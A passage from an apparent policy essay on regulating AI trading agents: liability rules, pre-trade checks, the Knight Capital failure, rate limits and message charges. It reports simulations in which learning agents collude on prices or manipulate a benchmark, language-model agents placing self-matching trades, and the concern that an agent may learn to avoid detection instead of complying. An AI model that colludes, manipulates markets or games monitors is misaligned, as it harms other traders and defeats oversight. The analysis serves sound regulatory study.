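Similar results had already appeared in simulated shops. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let learning programs set prices for competing products. The programs settled on prices above the competitive level without communicating, and they answered a price cut with a temporary price war. They needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this. Some critics find that reassuring, and it is for a shop that changes prices daily, because 500,000 rounds would take more than 1,300 years. At one round per millisecond, they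 would take a little over eight minutes. Conditions in real markets rarely stay the same for even that long, but a firm could train its agent in a simulator beforehand.

Manipulation has also appeared in simulations. *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman, 2023) describes a simulated trader with outside holdings whose value depended on a benchmark, a reference price calculated from trades in the market. Using deep reinforcement learning, the trader learned to move the benchmark in ways that reduced its profit from trading but increased its profit from the holdings. The researchers created this motive but did not specify a method. A bank could accidentally create the same motive by rewarding an agent for a whole desk's profit.

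None of this shows that agents collude in real markets. Hall said in 2024 that he was describing possible future uses and had seen nothing of the kind in the market. His worst case was an agent that behaves normally on an ordinary day but has learned that it can profit from instability, and so worsens a shock. The Financial Policy Committee repeated this concern in 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Autonomous AI Could Wreak Havoc on Stock Market, Bank of England Warns*.

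That October, Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets for the time being (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026 he was publicly warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The two statements are compatible because the first described current risk and the second described what agents could do.

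### Liability without intent

If nobody intended the harm, the law can focus on what the agent did, who ran it, who should pay or how carefully the firm behaved. None of these approaches requires establishing an opaque agent's intent, but each can deter useful trading as well as harmful trading.

#### Judging the effect

Under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, an order's legality already depends largely on its effect. An order can count as manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price. Regulators can fine a firm without proving intent, although EU law requires criminal penalties only in serious, intentional cases.

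Misleading orders are hard to tell from honest ones that their owners quickly withdrew. Suppose 10,000 agents trade in a market and ten of them spoof. A test that catches 99% of spoofers and wrongly flags 1% of honest agents would flag about ten spoofers and 100 honest agents. If the regulator fined them all, market makers would protect themselves by placing fewer orders, which would thin the order book and make crashes more likely.

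The test works much better on a long record of orders than on a single cancelled bid, which proves nothing. If a firm places thousands of large orders that almost never trade, always on the opposite side from small orders that do, that is good evidence of a misleading strategy, whether a person or a program devised it. The firm can try to show that it had legitimate reasons for its orders, but if its system is opaque, it may be unable to say what they were.

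Effect-based rules are also easier to train learning agents to follow. Hall suggested that firms could train agents to respect the regulatory rule book. A ban on orders that one intends to cancel provides very little training signal, but a firm can measure misleading effects, at least roughly, and subtract them from the agent's reward. The firm would then have to test whether the agent had learned to comply or merely to avoid detection, which Hall recognized as an unsolved problem across AI safety.

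#### Holding the principal responsible

Hall would hold the trading manager responsible for whatever the agent does. In his view, a manager who uses a complex model has chosen it over a simpler one. If the model behaves differently from the simplified account of it the manager relied on, "that difference is the manager's responsibility".

This determines who is responsible for the agent's actions, provided someone can trace them to its principal, but not whether an offence took place. When an employee commits fraud, the law can attribute the employee's intent to the employer, but an AI agent has no intent to attribute. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, therefore argue for judging AI by objective standards of behaviour.

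Attribution is also a heavy burden for firms that buy models from outside suppliers and may be unable to inspect them. Some buyers would give up useful tools, while others would press suppliers for better information or a promise of compensation, and that pressure is probably worth having.

#### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm its agent causes, however careful the firm was. The court does not need to explain the agent's behavior. If an agent earns $1 million and causes $2 million of harm to others each year, a firm that has to pay for that harm will fix the agent or switch it off.

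That condition often fails. A firm with $5 million in capital whose agent could cause $500 million of losses can lose at most 1% of that sum, so the threat of liability deters it too little. A large market maker, by contrast, would pay for all the harm but receive no credit for the benefit that other traders get from its orders, so it might reasonably leave the market. Compulsory insurance or higher capital requirements would help with small firms but would not stop large market makers from leaving.

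Causation is the bigger obstacle when agents fail together. In the crash version of the loop-gain example, the gain was 1.2 and each of the hundred agents contributed 0.012. Removing any one agent would have left the gain at 1.188, still enough for a crash. Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant, and each of the hundred firms could truthfully say yes. Charging each firm for the whole loss would collect a hundred times the damage. Charging each for 1% is more sensible, but it leaves out the buyers who cancelled their bids, even though the gain would have stayed at 0.6 if they hadn't.

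#### Duties of care

A duty of care requires the firm to take reasonable precautions. Hall's list would be a decent first draft of these: extensive training, tests in simulated markets with other agents, tight loss limits, constant monitoring, and stress tests that search for inputs that make the agent misbehave. He wanted the testing to continue after deployment, because an agent can forget what it learned or change in response to other agents.

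Courts often compare the cost of a precaution with the expected loss it prevents. If a $100,000 test cuts the yearly chance of a $50 million loss from 2% to 1%, it reduces the expected loss by $500,000 a year, and a firm that skips it is careless. Carelessness is fairly easy to prove because it depends on whether the firm ran the test. Careful firms can also expect not to be held liable, so they have less reason to abandon useful trading than under strict liability.

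The weakness of this duty is that a firm can take every accepted precaution and still cause harm, leaving other people to bear the loss. Firms may also treat the duty as a checklist. For learned spoofing, a reasonable compromise would be to take back the profit whenever the effect is clear, fine the firm only if it was careless, and reserve prison for people who meant to mislead. An honest firm would then lose only money it should not have made.

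Collusion is harder to regulate. US and EU competition law generally require an agreement or some form of coordination between firms, and agents that only watch prices may not meet that requirement. A rule based on effects would have to compare actual profits with those in a competitive market. Dou, Goldstein and Ji could calculate competitive profits because they had built the market themselves, but a regulator watching a real market sees only the prices that the agents produced. Duties of care would address collusion only if firms tested their agents alongside other firms' agents, since a program that has learned to trade lightly looks merely cautious when it trades alone.

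## Limits checked before each action

Firms usually use pre-action checks to enforce the limits their managers have approved. These checks are automatic tests that can reject an action before it takes effect. Financial regulators call them pre-trade controls.

### How a check works

Suppose an agent sends an order to buy 5,000 shares at $10.05, and the last trade was at $10.00. The broker's software first checks that the order's price is within 5% of the last trade, and the order passes. It then compares the order's value, $50,250, with a maximum of $100,000, and the order passes again. Finally, it adds that value to the $1.9 million of shares the agent already holds and the $70,000 of buy orders it has waiting in the order book. The total, $2,020,250, exceeds the agent's $2 million cap, so the software rejects the order before it reaches the exchange.

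The price test catches mistakes such as entering 2,000 shares at $2 as 2 shares at $2,000. The value test catches an extra zero. Many brokers also test for duplicates, in case a program is stuck in a loop. The position test catches a build-up of orders that each look normal.

The last test has to include waiting orders, because they could all trade before anyone reacts. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) therefore requires brokers to count orders when they enter the market, not when they trade. Some firms objected that most of their orders never trade, so the SEC let brokers discount waiting orders if a reasonable model supports it. If 5% of a market maker's bids usually trade, the broker might count $10 million of bids as $500,000. The discount is sensible on an ordinary day but least accurate in a crash, when the limit matters most, because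 sellers may take most of those bids at once.

These tests need only the order and some running totals, not the agent's reasons for acting, so they work equally well on a ten-line program and a neural network. They also limit some losses. An agent that holds at most $2 million of shares loses at most $200,000 if prices fall by 10%, however strangely it behaves.

A position cap limits only what the agent holds at one time. An agent that repeatedly buys 1,000 shares and sells them for two cents less per share loses $20 on each round trip. At 500 round trips a second, it loses $10,000 a second without ever holding more than 1,000 shares. A position cap therefore needs to be paired with a limit on total losses.

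The checks add little delay. When the US rule was new, A-Team Insight reported that several large brokers claimed delays of two or three microseconds, while one vendor claimed to run more than 20 checks in under 100 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) on special hardware. A similar product for the London Stock Exchange takes less than half a microsecond, according to WatersTechnology's *NanoSpeed to Provide Ultra-Fast Risk Checks to LSE*. These are sellers' figures, but even three microseconds is 0.3% of the gap between orders for an agent that sends 1,000 a second. A delay that small can still decide a race between two trading firms, so each has a reason to skip the checks if the other can skip them.

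### Who must run the checks

Before 2010 some US brokers let clients send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identity, with no checks. This was called naked access, and it saved the client time. The broker was legally responsible for the trades but might not know about them. The SEC gave the example of a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody noticed for two minutes, it would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

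Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, ended naked access. The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) covers any broker or dealer with access to a securities exchange or a similar private venue, including one that trades only for itself. The firm must reject orders that exceed pre-set credit or capital limits, have abnormal prices or sizes, or look like duplicates. It must keep the financial checks under its "direct and exclusive control", so it cannot rely on a client's assurance that the client runs its own checks. The firm must review the system every year, and its chief executive must certify it.

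Some firms wanted exchanges to run these checks. An exchange would treat every order alike, and no broker could attract clients by offering weaker checks. But a client can trade on several exchanges, and each sees only its own part of the client's position. The SEC kept the duty with brokers and let them use the exchanges' tools. For example, a broker that gives a client $1 million of credit across five exchanges could set a limit of $200,000 at each. The broker could not move unused credit between exchanges, so the client might have to stop trading on one while it still had $800,000 of credit on the others.

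The rule requires controls that are "reasonably designed" and leaves each broker to set its own limits. That flexibility is necessary, since a limit that suits a pension fund would stop a market maker within minutes, but it also makes weak limits harder to spot. *Market Access*, from FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, lists firms that could not justify their limits, firms that had no limits for some venues, and firms that had no procedures to ensure temporary increases were reversed.

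The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that run trading algorithms to limit the price, value, volume and frequency of their orders. A firm may submit an order that its checks have blocked only in exceptional circumstances and for a specific trade, after its risk managers have verified the order and a designated person has authorized it. *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls*, the UK Financial Conduct Authority's copy of another EU standard, requires trading venues to run their own price, value and volume checks.

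The firm's checks and the venue's checks overlap on purpose. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) advises firms not to rely solely on the venue's checks. A broker that gives clients direct access to a venue must also run checks separate from the clients' own. The briefing distinguishes soft blocks, which a trader may override after a warning, from hard blocks, which a trader may not override alone or avoid by splitting an order. The briefing is not binding, but national regulators are likely to use it. ESMA wrote it after a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets led to an EU-wide review. Most firms had built the checks into their trading, but their practices varied and were "not always robust".

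Ordinary investors who run their own agents may have less protection than these rules suggest. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* examined seven published trading agents built on language models and found that none of the released code enforced a position limit or stop-loss outside the model. Anyone who copies one of these designs depends on the broker's checks, which mainly protect the broker and the market, so an agent can lose all of a $5,000 account without breaking any credit limit.

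### Knight Capital

The best-known failure of pre-action checks happened at Knight Capital on 1 August 2012, more than a year after brokers first had to comply with Rule 15c3-5. Knight was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The following account comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

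Knight's order router split each customer's order, the parent order, into smaller child orders and sent them to exchanges. The router still contained an old function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had bought or sold and stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to another part of the program and did not test Power Peg again. After that change, Power Peg would keep sending child orders indefinitely if anyone switched it on.

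In July 2012 Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange program due to start on 1 August. The new code replaced Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the code to only seven of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

The first warnings came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when an internal system began sending e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

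After the opening, the eighth server received orders carrying the reused flag and started Power Peg. To fill 212 small customer orders, the router sent millions of child orders over about 45 minutes. More than four million of them traded, for 397 million shares in 154 companies. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owed another $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. It eventually lost more than $460 million.

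Soon after the opening, senior staff saw the positions growing in an account that Knight used for trades it could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop an order. The monitoring screen did not show the limit or raise an alarm, and it fell behind under heavy volume. Because the account collected trades from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the positions came from. They tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it, but this started Power Peg on those servers as well.

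Knight had some automatic checks, but most came before the router, so they tested the 212 parent orders, which were fine. Checks on the size of each child order would not have helped much, because the average trade was for about 100 shares, which is ordinary. Knight's price limit did not apply to the parent orders because they had arrived before the opening and were meant for the opening auction.

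Knight lacked a simple check comparing the orders entering the router with the orders leaving it. Another part of its system had already recorded the parent orders as complete but did not pass this information to the router. In its 2026 briefing, ESMA expects firms to make this comparison by checking the running total of child orders against the parent order, specifically to stop an algorithm caught in a loop.

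Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The penalty was small compared with the loss, which itself gave other brokers a strong incentive to connect their limits. Connected limits can still fail if somebody switches them off. Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026), in *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, describe four AI trading agents run by their own company, Hygentra. Software outside the model enforced the agents' stop-losses, but a configuration flag disabled the stop-losses from 13 to 25 August 2026.

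### What a position cap would have changed

Averaged over the 45 minutes, Knight's loss was about $170,000 a second. Knight made roughly 1,500 trades a second, so the average loss was about $115 a trade. The firm realized much of the loss later, when it got rid of the shares.

The unwanted positions totalled $6.65 billion, which means they grew by about $2.5 million a second, and the final loss was about 7% of their value. If the positions had grown steadily and lost the same percentage at any size, an automatic cap on them would have had these effects:

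| Cap on unwanted positions | Time until the cap stops trading | Approximate loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $2 million | 0.8 seconds | $140,000 |
| $100 million | 41 seconds | $7 million |
| $500 million | 3 minutes 23 seconds | $35 million |
| None | 45 minutes | $460 million |

The real losses under a cap would probably have been lower still, because Knight's own orders moved prices against it. In 37 of the companies, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%. A smaller position would have moved prices less and been easier to sell.

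Knight's $2 million limit was for a single account. A firm that handled a tenth of US share trading could not have operated under a firm-wide cap that low. A realistic cap might have been hundreds of millions of dollars, and reaching it would also have blocked legitimate customer orders. A firm-wide cap of $500 million would still have prevented more than 90% of the loss, without anyone needing to know what Power Peg was. Knight's staff spent the 45 minutes trying to diagnose the fault, when stopping the orders was more urgent.

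### Checks on language-model agents

Knight's router followed fixed rules. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested similar checks on agents that choose their own orders. Two of Anthropic's language models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, traded in a simulated market for one asset. Every 60 seconds of a 12-minute session, the model received the order book, its own orders and trades, and the reason for any rejection, and then sent new orders. In some sessions it had to buy 40 lots (units of the asset) cheaply, and in others it acted as a market maker.

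The researchers separated checks, which reject orders in advance, from detectors, which search the record afterwards for suspicious patterns. The basic checks limited an agent's position, the size of each order and the number of prices at which it could quote. They also rejected any order that would trade against the agent's own waiting order. Such a self-match looks like trading, although nothing has changed hands. A stricter version also capped the total size of an agent's waiting orders on each side of the book.

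Every alert about the models' conduct was for a self-match. Without checks, Sonnet triggered alerts in 10 of 30 market-making sessions, or in 2 of 30 when the instructions included a one-sentence reminder about conduct. Haiku triggered them in 3 of 240 sessions. With the checks on, neither model triggered any.

The checks also reduced useful trading. Sonnet's two-sided fills, meaning the smaller of the amounts it bought and sold in a session, fell by about 15%. Most of this drop seems to have come from the limit on the number of prices, which had nothing to do with the alerts. Of Sonnet's 89 rejected orders, 63 broke that limit, 16 would have been self-matches and 9 exceeded the total cap. A firm that cared only about self-matches could probably have prevented them with a much smaller loss of useful trading by using the self-match check alone.

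Nandi and colleagues warn that zero alerts do not show that an agent complies with the rules. If a check blocks self-matches, the detector can never find one, whatever the agent tries to do. Similarly, the total cap limited waiting orders to twice the amount normally available at the best prices, but the corresponding detector raised an alert only at three times that amount, so no agent could trigger it. In such cases, zero alerts are not evidence about the agent's conduct or the detector's reliability. A better record of the agent's behaviour would include the orders that the checks rejected.

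The experiment covered two models from one company in a simplified market, and the researchers dropped 7–8% of sessions because a reply was unreadable, so the 15% figure is a rough guide. The zero-alert result is more general because it follows from how the checks and detectors overlap.

Tighter limits are not always safer. Nandi and colleagues also tested simple programs that traded honestly. With the total cap at twice the normal amount, programs that were making a large purchase in stages were almost unaffected. When the researchers halved the cap, two of the market-making programs could hardly trade. In a real market, that would leave fewer bids in the order book to absorb a wave of selling.

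### Harm from permitted orders

Checking each order against a limit does not prevent harm that builds up over several orders, each within the limit. Running totals cover part of this gap, but only for quantities someone has thought to add up. If an agent misleads other traders with small, affordable orders, for example, its position and credit may look normal all day.

Credit limits test whether a firm can pay for its trades, but a firm that can pay may still disrupt the market. The large seller in the Flash Crash could presumably afford its trade, so all of its orders would probably have passed a credit check.

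The other gap is risk that builds up across firms. In the loop-gain example, no broker would reject the six-share orders or be able to see the orders from all hundred funds.

Some evidence suggests that individual limits can help with joint failures if every agent has them. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* simulated a market crash in which 400 language-model agents that sold when prices fell deepened the drop from 9.2% to 17.3%. Automatic freezes and hard loss limits, both enforced outside the model, removed this effect. But the researchers could give all the agents the same controls, whereas real firms choose their own limits without knowing what others have chosen.

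The EU standard requires firms to adjust their risk limits as prices and market liquidity change. This is prudent for each firm, but the effect on the market depends on which firms tighten their limits. In the crash version of the loop-gain example, if tighter limits halved the funds' selling, the gain would fall from 1.2 to 0.6 and the crash would die out. If they instead made market makers withdraw half of their remaining bids, the gain would rise to 2.4, even though every firm would still be obeying its own limits.

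## Rate limits and charges on activity

An agent can cause trouble by sending too many orders, even if each one passes the checks on size and price. A rate limit caps the number of actions an agent or account may take in a given period. Some venues charge for activity instead of capping it. Like pre-action checks, both approaches work on opaque agents.

### The token bucket

Online services and network equipment commonly enforce rate limits with an algorithm called the token bucket. Each account has a counter, the bucket, which holds at most *b* tokens. Every action uses up one token, and the system adds *r* tokens a second until the bucket is full. When the bucket is empty, the system delays or rejects further actions. In any period of *t* seconds, the agent can therefore take at most

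*b + rt*

actions. With *b* = 100 and *r* = 10, that allows 110 actions in one second and 700 in a minute. The capacity determines how large a burst can be, and the refill rate determines the pace afterwards.

The faulty agent in the earlier loss estimate, which performs 1,000 actions a second and loses $200 on each, would empty this bucket in about a tenth of a second. Its loss over ten seconds would fall from $2 million to $40,000. But the limit would not affect the five actions it takes in the first 5 milliseconds, and the shortest of the ultrafast crashes described earlier could have ended before the limit applied. A smaller bucket would restrict the agent sooner, but it would also block ordinary bursts, such as a market maker changing its prices after news.

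The bucket counts actions regardless of size. In the loop-gain example, a fund restricted to one order a second could sell 60 shares at once instead of six shares ten times. The limit would put more time between rounds of selling without reducing the gain. That helps only if something else, such as a circuit breaker, stops the selling in the extra time.

The limit also depends on who counts as one actor. If one firm controls 500 accounts and each has its own bucket, the firm can take 55,000 actions in the first second instead of 110. A single bucket for the firm would fix this, provided the venue can stop one principal from posing as many. A single bucket for the whole venue would remove the need to know who owns each account, but one faulty agent could then use up all the tokens and block everyone else.

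The Shanghai Stock Exchange is adding a hard cap on order rates to its next trading system. According to its technical guide for brokers and other participants, *新竞价新综业若干技术调整市场参与人技术实施指南* (2026), each "flow right" will allow 50 orders a second, so a participant with 20 rights can send 1,000. Since the cap applies to the participant as a whole, a broker would still need to limit each client to stop one client's runaway agent from using capacity that the others need.

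### Caps, ratios and charges

An order-to-trade ratio is the number of messages a trader sends about orders, including changes and cancellations, divided by the number of trades that result. A trader who sends 7,000 messages and makes 100 trades has a ratio of 70. A venue can forbid high ratios or charge for them. It can also charge a small fee for every message.

The reason for charging is that messages impose costs on others. The exchange and everyone who reads its data must pay for enough computing power and bandwidth to handle them. Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard (2018), in *Throttling hyperactive robots*, compare such a charge to a road toll that encourages drivers to avoid the rush hour.

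Charges do very little to limit a fault in progress. Canada's regulator charged roughly $0.00022 a message in April 2012, as Malinova, Park and Riordan report in *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?* (2013). At that rate, the faulty agent would owe 22 cents a second while losing $200,000 a second. Charges do influence agents' designers, who have time to remove wasteful messages. They could also influence a learning agent if the firm subtracts them from the agent's reward during training.

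Ratio rules have a different weakness. They can miss a faulty agent that trades a lot, because its ratio can be low. Knight Capital's router traded so heavily that it would probably have stayed within a ratio limit. Traders can also lower their ratio by making tiny, pointless trades. The Oslo Stock Exchange anticipated this and does not count executed orders worth less than 500 kroner (a little under $90 when the rule began).

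Of the three instruments, only the hard cap can stop a runaway agent while it is running. Ratios and charges are better suited to agents that work as intended but send more messages than they need.

### Evidence from Canada and Oslo

Canada and Norway both introduced charges in 2012, with different effects on the bid-ask spread (the gap between the best bid and the best ask).

Canada's regulator had charged for trades to recover the cost of monitoring the markets. From 1 April it also charged for every message. Malinova and colleagues compared trading in the shares of 248 companies in March and April. The number of messages fell by about 30%, and spreads rose by 9%. *High Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades* (2019) found a smaller drop of about 20% in messages from high-frequency traders.

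The likely explanation involves market makers. In the data, 94 of the 3,516 trader identifiers produced 82% of the messages, and their waiting orders supplied one side of about 48% of all trades. A market maker that pays for each update has a reason to update less often. Other traders are then more likely to trade against an outdated price, so the market maker widens its spread to cover the risk. Consistent with this, after the change prices moved further against the owners of waiting orders in the five minutes following a trade. The wider spread did not fully make up for these larger moves. Ordinary investors paid no more when they traded immediately but earned less on orders they left waiting. According to Jørgensen and colleagues, a 2016 version of the study did find higher costs for ordinary investors.

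The charge looks too small to have caused these effects. An average trader among the 94 sent about 250,000 messages a day, which would have cost $55. Malinova and colleagues point out that nobody knew the price in advance, because the regulator divided its costs among traders each month by their share of activity. Traders may have cut back in case the bill was much larger. If so, a fixed, published price would have done less damage. The study has no comparison group of unaffected shares, so other events in April may have contributed.

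Oslo's charge, announced in May 2012 and in force from September, was much narrower. Members paid 0.05 kroner, less than one US cent, for each message above a monthly ratio of 70. The exchange did not count orders that stayed unchanged for more than one second, or changes that improved an order's price or size. This helped market makers, who raise both their bid and their ask when a share's price rises. The higher bid was an improvement, so it did not count. The higher ask was worse for buyers, but it counted only if the old ask had been there for one second or less.

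Jørgensen and colleagues found no significant effect on spreads, volatility or the number of shares on offer at the best prices. They contrast this with Italy, where another study found that spreads rose by 15% after the exchange began charging for high ratios.

| Market | What traders paid for | Exemptions | Spreads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canada | Every message | Some for registered market makers | Up 9% |
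| Italy | Messages above 100 per trade, measured daily | None for orders that stay or improve the price | Up 15% |
| Oslo | Messages above 70 per trade, measured monthly | Orders that stay for a second; changes that improve the order | No significant change |

The main Oslo test, which compared shares with high and low ratios, could easily have missed a rise in spreads as large as Canada's 9%. High-ratio shares had an average spread of about 1.9%, so a 9% rise would have been only 0.17 percentage points, and the test's margin of error was at least 0.2 points either way. A second comparison, of the same shares on Oslo and on rival exchanges, is more convincing. Oslo's spreads narrowed slightly relative to the others.

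It is also unclear how much the charge changed traders' behaviour. Where a member's ratio in a share was above 50 in May, it had fallen by 36% on average by September. But extreme ratios tend to fall without any intervention, and only 64 of the 2,375 cases were this high. The comparison of high-ratio and low-ratio shares also showed a fall, but it was not statistically significant.

Jørgensen and colleagues credit Oslo's exemptions for the absence of harm. That is plausible, but Oslo's charge also affected far fewer traders than Canada's, and a mild charge might have been harmless even without exemptions.

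### China's thresholds for high-frequency trading

China uses message counts mainly to decide which traders have extra duties. Under Shanghai Stock Exchange (上海证券交易所) rules that took effect on 7 July 2025, an account is high-frequency if its orders and cancellations reach 300 in a second or 20,000 in a day. *China's New Regulations on Programme Trading* (Yang, May 2026), a lawyer's summary, gives the same thresholds.

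The daily threshold is much stricter. An account sending 300 messages a second would reach it in 67 seconds, and one averaging 1.4 messages a second would reach it within a four-hour trading day.

Everyone who trades by program in Shanghai must report their funding, main strategies, software and maximum order rate before they start. High-frequency traders must also report where their servers are, how they tested their systems and what they will do if a system fails. Their brokers must monitor them in real time and intervene immediately if their trading may become abnormal. The exchange may punish them more severely and charge them extra for messages, cancellations and market data. When Simmons & Simmons summarized the rules in *CSRC's New Rules on Programme Trading in China*, the exchanges had not yet published these charges.

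The exchanges gave two reasons for monitoring message rates, according to 环球网's *沪深交易所7月7日起对程序化交易实行实时监控* (2025), a Chinese news report. A programming error could flood an exchange with faulty orders and endanger its systems, and rapid cancellations may mean the trader never intended to trade. The Shanghai exchange had also warned that similar strategies can increase volatility, as Global Times reported in *China's stock exchanges ramp up scrutiny of program trading* (2025). Thresholds for single accounts do little to prevent this, since hundreds of similar agents can each stay below them.

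A firm could also stay below them by spreading its orders over several accounts. The Shanghai rules forbid institutions from splitting investment products to avoid monitoring for abnormal trading. China's futures exchanges go further by counting accounts under common control as one client when they determine who is trading by program, according to Chambers' *futures exchanges released the administrative measures for program trading*.

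These rules may soon become tighter. In June 2026, China's top securities regulator promised stronger regulation of program trading (Yiu, *China will enhance regulation of programme trading*, 2026). In August, 杨 reported in *交易所接入规范落地，券商服务器柜台迎调整，量化机构寻求机房解决方案* (2026) on a planned minimum delay of 2 milliseconds for messages to and from the exchanges.

### Congestion control on the internet

The internet also has many independent programs sharing one system, and its engineers had to manage that sharing without knowing what the programs were for. Computers send data in small packets, which routers pass along. When packets arrive faster than a router can forward them, it queues them, and once the queue is full it discards new arrivals.

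This arrangement broke down in October 1986. Network researcher Van Jacobson reported in *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (1988) that the data rate between the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, about 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits a second to 40. Computers were resending packets whenever confirmation of delivery took too long. The copies lengthened the queues, which delayed more confirmations and led to more copies. In the loop-gain model, the gain had risen above 1, although each computer was following a sensible rule.

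Jacobson's solution was to make senders slow down when packets go missing. In the simplest version, each sender limits the number of packets it has in transit. It raises the limit by one after each round trip without a loss, and halves it after a loss. After a loss, a sender with a limit of 20 drops to 10 and needs ten round trips to get back to 20, or half a second if each trip takes 50 milliseconds.

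This rule also makes the senders' shares more equal. Suppose two senders share a link that can hold 40 packets, and one has 30 in transit while the other has 10. After a loss they drop to 15 and 5. Both then add one packet per trip until they reach 25 and 15, when the link is full again. The gap has shrunk from 20 to 10, and it halves again each time both senders lose packets.

But senders do not have to cooperate. A sender that ignores losses and keeps 30 packets in transit leaves room for only 10 from everybody else. To protect the other senders, engineers designed a method called fair queueing, in which a router keeps a separate queue for each connection and takes packets from the queues in turn. If ten busy connections share a router that forwards 1,000 packets a second, each can send 100 a second. A sender that tries to send 5,000 fills its own queue and loses the excess.

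Fair queueing would also stop one agent from using up all the tokens in a venue-wide bucket. But the router shares turns equally among connections rather than among their owners, so a program that opens 20 connections gets 20 turns. If nine other programs have one connection each, the program with 20 sends 20 of every 29 packets and takes 69% of the capacity.

A trading venue could copy both methods by tightening its limits when overloaded and sharing its capacity among firms. However, while a computer can resend a late file with little harm, a trader whose cancellation arrives late may already have bought a falling share.

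### Updating prices and withdrawing in a crisis

The main objection to hard caps in markets is that they can stop market makers from cancelling outdated orders in time. Suppose a market maker has a bid and an ask in each of 200 stocks, 400 orders in all, and its account has the token bucket described above. Bad news then makes all its prices wrong. The market maker can cancel 100 orders at once but needs another 30 seconds to cancel the rest, and faster traders will trade against the outdated prices long before then. A market maker that expects this will offer fewer shares or demand a wider spread on ordinary days, much as Canadian market makers did.

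The usual reply is to exempt cancellations from the cap. The number of messages is still limited, because a trader can cancel each order only once. If the market maker starts with 400 orders, it could send at most 700 new orders and 1,100 cancellations in a minute, as long as the venue counts attempts to cancel nonexistent orders toward the cap.

The exemption protects the market maker more than the market. The market maker could now withdraw all 400 orders immediately, but it would still need 30 seconds to place 400 new ones. Bids could disappear faster than they could return, which is bad in a crash. The recovery from the Flash Crash probably depended on buyers coming back within seconds.

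Charges avoid this problem because a trader can pay and keep cancelling. Even if all 400 cancellations counted towards Oslo's charge, they would cost 20 kroner (about $3.50), far less than the losses they prevent. But if a charge is low enough for traders to pay in a crisis, it is too low to stop a faulty agent.

Another option is to exempt market makers from the cap altogether. Shanghai has separate rules for registered market makers, and Canada exempted some of its market makers from parts of its charge. The Canadian exemptions did not cover firms that made markets informally, which included many of the traders who kept spreads narrow. In a thesis on EU law, *Regulating algorithmic trading in the new capital markets*, Martins Pereira (2020) argues more generally that high-frequency trading should not be a regulatory category, because its strategies differ so much in their benefits and risks.

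Oslo's approach of exempting useful messages, whoever sends them, seems better. A venue with a hard cap could exempt cancellations and also new bids above the current best bid, so that buyers could return to a falling market as quickly as they left. However, a faulty agent might keep raising its own bid without ever reaching the cap, and the venue would then depend on the pre-action checks on price and position to stop it.

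## Deliberate delays and batched decisions

A venue can also change when actions take effect without limiting their number. It can delay each order briefly, which traders call a speed bump, or collect orders over an interval and process them together. Economists and exchanges developed both ideas to end races between fast traders. Some researchers now want to delay AI agents' actions to give people time to intervene, which requires much longer delays.

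### Why tiny speed advantages pay

Exchanges normally process orders one at a time, as they arrive. Suppose a market maker offers 1,000 shares at $10.00, and public news raises their value to $10.05. Ten firms, including the market maker, see the news at the same instant and react equally fast. The market maker sends a cancellation and the other nine send orders to buy. One of the ten messages has to come first, and nine times out of ten it is an order to buy, which costs the market maker $50.

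This practice is called latency arbitrage, or sniping. Cramton, Budish and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the design of the market for it. The ten firms all have the same information, but under the market's rules one of them profits. A firm that becomes a microsecond faster than the rest wins every time, so each has a reason to pay for that extra speed, and once they have all paid, none has an advantage. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma whose costs investors bear through wider spreads.

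Most market data cannot show these races because they leave out the losers' failed attempts to trade or cancel. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) notes this gap in the public data feed of CME, the big Chicago futures exchange. For *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) used a legal request to get every message, including failed ones, that the London Stock Exchange handled for 350 companies over nine weeks in 2015.

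The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the winner's message arrived slightly later than the loser's, but random variation inside the exchange's computers put it first. Six firms won 82% of the races. The average race was worth only about £2, but races made up 22% of trading volume.

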